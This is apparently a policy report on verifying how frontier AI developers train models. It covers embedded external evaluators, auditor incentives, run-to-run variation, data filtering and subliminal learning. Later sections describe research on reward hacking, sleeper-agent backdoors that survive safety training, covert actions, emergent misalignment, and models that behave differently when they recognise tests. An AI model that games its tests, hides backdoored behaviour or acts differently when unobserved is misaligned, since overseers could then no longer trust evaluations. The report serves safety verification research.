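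More time with the finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can cause serious harm inside the company long before release, and that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model. Testing the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

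On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them, talk to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. The last task is close to process verification. The announcement also says that many details remain unsettled and that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

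OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, and the published terms are specific enough to compare.

Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for the pilot, including whether training gives models a reason to undermine their developers' controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that the team will get relevant code and data, intermediate versions of models, and results from reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and any available reasoning. An inspector would need much of the same evidence to check compliance with the ban on showing a model's chain of thought to graders. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing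 it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

The arrangement with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, covers six weeks from early December. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with safety case documents and many transcripts from past training and test runs. Transluce says this access is not "employee-like", but its staff can ask for more and will publicly report what they asked for and what OpenAI refused.

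| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four claims about whether models undermine oversight | OpenAI selects the employees it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
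| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

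For an agreement about procedures, a more important gap is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Zvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo and METR will examine training records, but their purpose is to learn how models behave. The pilots may show how much outsiders can learn from inside a developer and could give future inspectors useful experience with the records, but they will produce little direct evidence that a developer carried out a promised procedure.

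### Who controls what evaluators publish?

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take what they learned to competitors.

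Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators that had worked with it before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

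Those terms are better than the ones OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything and classed all output from unreleased models as confidential. Under the new agreement, Transluce has editorial control, although OpenAI can still ask it to redact non-public information. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

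Secrets and findings can be hard to separate. If a developer left a dangerous subject out of its filter, the list of subjects it did filter is both proprietary and the evidence of the failure. Evaluators can warn readers that a redaction affected their conclusions, but a rival state would want the evidence itself.

Under the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so publicly. This rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but if an engineer mentions an undeclared training run, the evaluators can't report it unless the developer confirms it or they find the run themselves. Interviews are valuable in process verification largely because they don't depend on the developer's official account, so an agreement should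 let inspectors report what people tell them without asking the developer to confirm it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. A company spokesperson said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

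Public evidence does not show which account is right. The effect on witnesses could be similar either way, since an employee who can't tell which conversations are safe will probably say less. An agreement would need to specify what staff may tell an inspector and protect those who stay within the rules. Otherwise, a developer could comply with every term about access and inspectors could still find nobody willing to talk.

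### Voluntary promises and the law

So far, the embedded programmes rest mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord is voluntary and, according to Reuters, does not say how the reviews should work. OpenAI has presented its November programme partly as a response to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

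A company can therefore satisfy the accord by granting narrow access and allowing a short visit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify their extent. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Audits under American law could give a foreign government some reassurance, but the reports would go to American authorities, and the foreign government would have to trust both them and the auditor.

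### Who should choose and pay the checker?

Anthropic pays Accenture for the embedded evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. According to NPR, Accenture promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in other companies. Findings that hurt Anthropic's reputation could therefore also hurt the sales of the evaluator's parent company.

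On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers published an open letter about such conflicts. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the second condition. Anthropic said it was funding the work directly because it was urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from governments or a shared pool.

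Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on evaluators to please developers. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies. But METR has disclosed that it gets free use of the companies' products and access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets the extra access it asks for. A developer that chooses its evaluators can invite a more agreeable one next time.

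An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers made several changes together:

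- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Other engineers went back to some factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors in the reformed group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups and were more truthful in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest people. In response, the factories cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from one another). The worst polluters made the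 largest cuts.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories got them all together. Pollution is also easier to check than most of what an AI evaluator reports, since a second engineer can put another probe in the same chimney. The result should apply best to the parts of an agreed procedure that have a definite right answer, such as whether a seal was intact or a hash matched. Two teams might disagree in good faith about whether a model's training "did not incentivise" bad behaviour.

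An agreement could copy most of the package. The two states would approve a list of inspectors, assign them by lot and pay them from a joint fund. A second team would recheck a random fifth of their observations. An inspector who falsified ten observations would have about an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked. The developer would have to preserve the seals, logs and samples until the second team had seen them.

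### When the witness works for a rival state

In Gujarat, auditors had a reason to be too lenient. An inspector from a rival state might instead invent violations or use the visit to steal the developer's methods. Rechecks and joint signatures help against false accusations, but they don't prevent spying. Searching inspectors' bags isn't enough either, because a new training method may fit into a few sentences that an inspector can remember.

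AI companies already worry about friendly evaluators leaking secrets. According to Reuters, they have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Between rival states, it would be normal to escort inspectors constantly. An inspector could follow a fixed route and leave phones and cameras outside. Engineers would turn off any screens the inspector didn't need to see.

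The inspectors would worry that the developer had tampered with any equipment it gave them, and the developer would not want them to bring their own. Random choice can help here too. The developer could supply ten identical laptops for computing hashes, and the inspectors would pick one at random to use and take several others away to examine. If the developer had altered all ten, the examination could reveal it. If it had altered only one, the inspectors would have a 10 per cent chance of using it.

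Both states would also vet the inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, each side submitted a list of proposed inspectors, and the other could object to names on it. Similarly, OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who enter its offices, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An unlimited right to refuse would let a developer's government reject every competent candidate, so the agreement could allow each state to refuse, say, ten names out of 40 without giving a reason.

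Restricting what inspectors see makes it harder for them to notice anything unexpected, and zero-knowledge proofs have the same drawback. A joint team could reduce this problem by dividing the work. The rival's own inspectors would handle the dice, seals and serial numbers, which reveal little about how the developer trains its models. Specialists from countries that both sides trust would read the logs and data samples in a secure room and answer set questions, such as whether every sampled document had passed the filter. The specialists would become targets for both states' intelligence agencies, so the developer would still want to limit how much any one of them read.

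Interviews would lose the most value if the inspectors came from a rival state. An American engineer who talks to METR may risk losing a job, but one who tells a foreign government's inspector about a secret training run could face prosecution for espionage. Few would speak without their government's approval, and those who had it might be repeating an agreed story. Rival states should therefore put little weight on what employees tell inspectors, and use inspectors mainly to guard the machines and pick the samples. The monitors at Votkinsk did much the same with missiles, and did not need factory workers to confide in them.

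## Does the same procedure give the same model twice?

Repeating the same training usually produces a model with similar average scores, but the new model may differ greatly in behaviour that training did not reward or the tests did not cover. For *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 20 times by the same procedure. The 20 models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the problems, but admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of their failures. Proof that a developer followed the agreed procedure in one run is therefore evidence about the model from that run, but much weaker evidence about a model from another run.

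### Where the differences come from

Two training runs with different seeds start from different weights and process the same documents in a different order. Using the same seed does not guarantee the same model, because chips may round numbers differently each time. Chang, Kuo and colleagues repeated a billion-weight model's pretraining twice with the same seed and starting weights (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026). After the same safety training, the repeats resembled the original only slightly more than models from other seeds did.

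Small differences can grow from step to step. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that runs quickly became less sensitive to such changes as training went on. This sensitivity may last longer in reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues restored a saved state from halfway through a run and continued it ten times, changing only the later random choices. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the share of failures that the final models admitted ranged from 11 to 88 per cent.

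Written procedures also leave some details unspecified. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch into smaller pieces for the chips. Six ways of dividing the batch produced models that admitted between 19 and 85 per cent of their failures, although the division would make no difference in exact arithmetic. When they repeated one setting five times, the results matched to the last bit. A treaty annex could specify this setting, but only if its drafters knew that it mattered.

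A model's answers vary too, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the same model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. An inspector therefore has to ask each question many times before concluding that two models differ.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

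McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another if both contain the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on data like the training data. If those models behave differently on other data, the procedure cannot select the right one, and the model it returns depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed.

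They found this in several practical systems. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seed had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated photographs. Ten models that detect eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test.

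For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' scores agreed well with human ratings, at correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the models differed in how strongly they linked occupations to gender. The correlation between those links and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. They concluded that a stress test's result applies to the particular weights tested, not to the method that produced them.

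Newer models show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a speech-recognition model trained six times, each with a different random seed. Its error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points on recordings similar to the training data and by 8.57 points on another collection.

### Fifty pretraining runs

However, many measured properties are stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and the models went through similar phases of learning at similar times.

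Their individual answers agreed less well. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, as for random guesses among four options, a κ of 0.5 means two models gave the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time.

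Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy. Both had sudden jumps in training error, which a verifier could see in a training transcript. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model, so a developer that had repeated only the runs of smaller models would have had no warning of such outliers.

Average scores are not always stable either. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, although in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs that differed only in their seed had averages of 54.0 to 54.5.

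### Repeating the safety training

Chang and colleagues tested whether safety training evens out the differences between pretraining runs. They took models pretrained on 25 data sets, with three seeds each, and made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training examples in a different order. They sent the 150 safety-trained models 3,212 prompts designed to trick a model into answering a harmful request, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

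| What two models shared | Correlation between their failures to refuse |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating only the safety training therefore barely changed which prompts a model failed to refuse. Repeating the pretraining changed this much more, almost as much as also changing the data. The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, explaining about half the variation in that rate.

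With a correlation of 0.811, the models still have a lot in common. Chang and colleagues took the best-performing tenth of prompts on one model and tried them on a model from another run with the same data. The second model answered them only about 7 per cent less often. Tests on one model would therefore find many of the next one's weaknesses, but not all.

Other repeats of safety training have given fairly stable results for refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three versions of refusal training on a model with 8 billion weights. The rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between seeds, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. *HARC* (2026) describes a safety-training method whose main results held across three seeds.

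Behaviour that the training does not directly reward seems less reliable. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the model had to combine four numbers to reach a target. It had already learned to report its failures, but the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only correct answers. The share of failures admitted also varied widely between repeats with models of 7 billion and 32 billion weights, though at those sizes the success rate varied more as well. Smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show such a large spread.

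Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, can also depend on the seed. In *hacktrace* (2026), the model wrote programs, and in some runs it learned to pass the visible tests without solving the whole problem. Under one training setting, seven of ten runs ended with an honest model, two with a reward-hacking model, and one with a model that had stopped solving anything. Under another setting, one run ended with an honest model, seven with a reward-hacking model, and two with a model that had stopped solving anything. The setting greatly changed the odds, but a developer who followed the better procedure exactly could still have ended up with a model that cheats.

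None of these studies repeated the full safety training of a leading model, partly because of the cost. Chang and colleagues cite ten pretraining runs of a model with 7 billion weights. Each run took about 15,000 hours of chip time, and leading models are far larger.

Feng and colleagues also found ways to make behaviour more repeatable. They trained a model to say "Thanks for the question" without giving it a rule for when to do so, and after reinforcement learning the phrase appeared in none to 90 per cent of answers, depending on the run. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly to the end. To make failure reports more repeatable, they penalised the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour on problems it got wrong. This cut the standard deviation between runs from 19 percentage points to 9, but the model solved fewer problems.

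The drafters of a safety-training clause could use the same approach. The invented reward, R = h − 5v, covers helpfulness and violations of the behavioural specification. If the specification does not mention admitting mistakes, two compliant runs may differ greatly in whether the model admits them. Adding a rule would probably help, but only for behaviour the drafters had thought of.

### Emergent misalignment

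In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. This narrow training also changed the model's behaviour outside coding. It gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that it wanted to take over the world. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tried 12 open models with two seeds each. They compared every model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and the rest with neither.

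The three mixed results may make the seeds look more important than they were. All three models moved in the same direction with both seeds. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B got worse by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger change was statistically significant. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that measured rates of emergent misalignment also depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, so differences between studies are not a good guide to differences between runs.

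The timing of misalignment is a more practical problem for an agreement. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model several times during 40 steps of training and looked for the last version that was not yet significantly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, this was the version from step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A procedure that required stopping at step 20 would have ended the first run before significant misalignment appeared and the second run after it.

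Some evidence points towards stability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, looking for runs that learned it equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples. Small details of the data may matter more, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples.

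### How many safe runs would be enough?

Suppose a developer repeats the agreed procedure ten times and all ten models pass every test. If each run independently has a probability q of producing an unsafe model, and the tests always detect one, the chance of ten clean results is

(1 − q)^10

This probability falls to 5 per cent when q is about 26 per cent, so ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The table shows how slowly this limit falls with more clean runs. The times are for a cluster of 100,000 chips. They use the earlier estimates of 1.4 million chip-days to pretrain a model with a trillion weights and 56 chip-days for a short fine-tuning job.

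| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time to repeat the pretraining | Time to repeat the fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5 months | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 9 months | 16 minutes |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 2 years 3 months | 48 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | About 11.5 years | 4 hours |

Developers could feasibly repeat a short course of safety training 59 times, but not the pretraining. If all 59 repeats start from the same pretrained weights, they provide little evidence about the next pretraining run. Chang and colleagues found that most of the variation in which prompts models failed to refuse came from pretraining.

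The limit also covers only failures the tests can detect. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 59 clean results are no evidence of how it behaves at other times.

### Training until a model passes

Variation between runs gives a dishonest developer another opportunity. Suppose a flawed model has a 5 per cent chance of passing the agreed tests. If the developer trains 14 flawed models, the chance that at least one passes is

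1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51 per cent

With 45 attempts, the chance that at least one model passes is 90 per cent. The developer can then submit that model with a genuine transcript and a genuine test record. It may not intend to cheat, because retraining is an obvious response to a failed test.

Choosing the best of many runs can also make a procedure look better than it is. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best BERT model from many seeds scored substantially higher than a typical single run. Part of such a lead may be luck with the test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of a smaller BERT, the top 15 per cent on one set of questions scored only 0.09 percentage points above average on another. A verifier should therefore retest the chosen model on new tasks.

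The developer should also have to record every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones, because many failures suggest that the procedure often produces flawed models. Suppose a good model passes the tests 95 per cent of the time and a flawed one 5 per cent. If half of all runs produce flawed models, a model that passes has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed. If 90 per cent of runs do, the chance is 32 per cent. A pass after 13 failures should therefore worry the verifier much more than a pass at the first attempt.

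This would be hard to enforce for safety training, because compute accounting could easily miss 14 short fine-tuning jobs. Keeping the test tasks secret would help, because the developer could not check privately which model would pass. But it could still use similar tasks of its own to pick a promising model.

A better defence is to leave the developer nothing to choose. The developer would commit to the pretrained weights, and both sides would then jointly generate the seed for the safety training, as in the inspectors' dice procedure. The annex would also fix the type and number of chips, how they divide each batch, and software that gives identical results every time. The declared run would have only one possible outcome, which secret practice runs with other seeds would not change. If that model failed the tests, the two sides could record the failure and draw a new seed. This defence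 depends on large clusters repeating their calculations exactly, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured on only eight chips.

### From small models to large ones

Since nobody can afford dozens of full-size runs, developers will want to validate a procedure on small models, but the results may not hold for large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Testing the same fine-tuning on models with 8 billion weights would have suggested that it was harmless.

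Results may not carry over between models of the same size either. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used one reinforcement learning set-up on several models with 7 or 8 billion weights. After training, two Qwen models exploited a flaw in the reward more than 96 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 almost never did, even when its training data had included examples of the exploit.

Some behaviour can still be predicted across model sizes, though. *SimHack* (2026) describes a method for forecasting the training step at which at least half of a model's attempts involve reward hacking. Its median error was 11.3 per cent, and it worked reasonably well for model sizes it had not seen. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training increased stereotyped answers as a side effect with all three seeds, but the size of the increase varied 2.2-fold.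 Small repeats may therefore indicate which problems to expect, but not how bad they will be.

To save compute, an agreement could first use small models to reject bad procedures, and then require a few repeats of the safety training at full size. It should still require the verifier to test each new model, even if the procedure is certified and the developer proves that it followed every step again.

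## How strong is the evidence that the procedures make models safer?

The best evidence is for data filtering, but it covers only a model's knowledge. Experiments show that filtering can keep dangerous biology out of a small model and make it hard for outsiders to put it back. Safety training makes models refuse more harmful requests and misbehave less in tests, but developers can't tell how much of the improvement carries over to real use. Testing has stopped the release of one leading model. None of the three clauses yet specifies a validated procedure for producing an aligned model.

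The evidence concerns two kinds of safety. Protection against misuse means that people who want to do harm get little help from the model. Alignment concerns what the model does of its own accord. One kind doesn't guarantee the other, since a model that knows no virology may still deceive its developer, and a perfectly obedient model would help anyone allowed to give it orders, including someone who wanted to do harm.

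### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter searched every document for terms typical of dangerous biology. In one version, a classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

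The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, where the models never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores in other subjects.

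O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Attackers can usually undo those methods within a few hundred steps.

Each attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so computing power is no obstacle, but getting good data may be. The data sets and tests used in the experiment cost over $200,000 to make, which might stop a small group of terrorists but not a government. The result should therefore be more reassuring to a state that fears leaks to terrorists than to a state that fears the other side's army.

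Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in its prompt.

Drafters should also check whether their filter resembles the one in the experiment. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than necessary, discarding 8.4 per cent of pretraining documents. The draft data clause lets a developer delete at most 1 per cent of harmless passages, so the clause would probably forbid the filter they used. A more selective filter would need its own experiment, preferably on a larger model.

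### Filtering for behaviour

Filtering's success with biology may not extend to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other studies that filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data and sometimes produced models that were easier to trick. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, while a general tendency, such as being willing to help with a crime, doesn't depend on precise knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering can suppress dangerous abilities and hypothesised that it would also work for alignment, but did not test this.

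*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data improved alignment more than only filtering out discussion of misbehaving ones. An agreement that regulated only deletions would not cover such additions.

A stranger problem is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that doesn't mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025:

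1. A "teacher" model gets an instruction to love cats, and then writes lists of random numbers.
2. Software deletes every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction.
4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

A classifier that flags references to cats would find nothing to delete. Later work found the same effect in ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that training a student model on paraphrases written by a dolphin-loving model raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. The rise was almost as large, at 18.1 points, when the paraphrased text contradicted that preference.

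Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In one test, a Qwen model's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent, but only to 12.9 per cent when they removed the standing instructions present during training. The effect appeared with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and vanished when they trained all the weights. If that holds generally, the effect is more of a risk in short fine-tuning runs than in pretraining. However, Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, a replication from September 2026, reproduced the effect reliably, but its size depended on the trait, the task and the model, and one model did not show it.

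Known countermeasures generally require someone to know which trait to look for, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026). Cats and dolphins are harmless stand-ins, but a misaligned teacher might pass on something worse. The data clause should therefore require developers to record which model wrote any artificial text, and to test that model too. Better filters may also help, such as the one in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts which training examples will cause misalignment. It was tested on 1,000 conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. On three of the four models, training on the data it filtered added less misalignment than any alternative, and on the fourth the filter tied with an ordinary classifier.

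### Defects that survive safety training

Safety training can change how a model responds to harmful requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits new training techniques with making that model significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But later models can lose these gains. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance in those two models, the next it released, and adjusted their refusals.

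People have long doubted whether safety training can correct a model's own aims. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given a trigger. One model wrote secure code if its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden flaws if the year was 2024. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive all the standard safety training they applied, including training on prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Training on those prompts sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which made it look safer in tests without making it safer.

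Hubinger and colleagues' result shows that a developer could complete every step of the safety-training clause and still leave an existing defect in place. Because they planted the defect themselves, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. Souly and colleagues have since shown that planting a trigger takes few documents. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can amplify a tendency to behave differently depending on oversight. The model in that experiment mentioned being tested in at most 1 per cent of attempts, compared with 6 to 23 per cent for the original model and a control. Inspectors searching its written reasoning for signs that it recognised tests would have found almost none.

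### Anti-scheming training, and models that notice tests

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study in which they tried to train models against scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims their developer doesn't share. They measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information that matters to the task. They taught versions of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read written rules against such behaviour and reason about them before acting. Covert actions became far less common, including in situations unlike those used in training, but did not disappear.

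The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that when the researchers added or removed such remarks, the rate of covert actions changed. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing that they were being tested.

Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share a of all tests, and acts covertly at rate x in those and at rate y in the rest. Testers will measure

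a · x + (1 − a) · y

Suppose that before training, a model recognises 20 per cent of tests as tests. It never acts covertly in those, but it does in 5 per cent of the rest, so the measured rate of covert action is 4 per cent. If training raises the share it recognises to 90 per cent and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls eightfold, to 0.5 per cent, although the model behaves exactly as before whenever it takes a situation to be real.

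Nobody knows how close real models come to this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. But a model can register that it is being tested without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. The classifier scored above 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

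Models that appear to scheme in experiments may sometimes be trying to please their evaluators. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that some apparent scheming had more to do with scores and ratings than with avoiding detection. That would be less alarming than real scheming, but it wouldn't make the test reliable, because a model that tries to please evaluators may still behave differently when no one is evaluating it.

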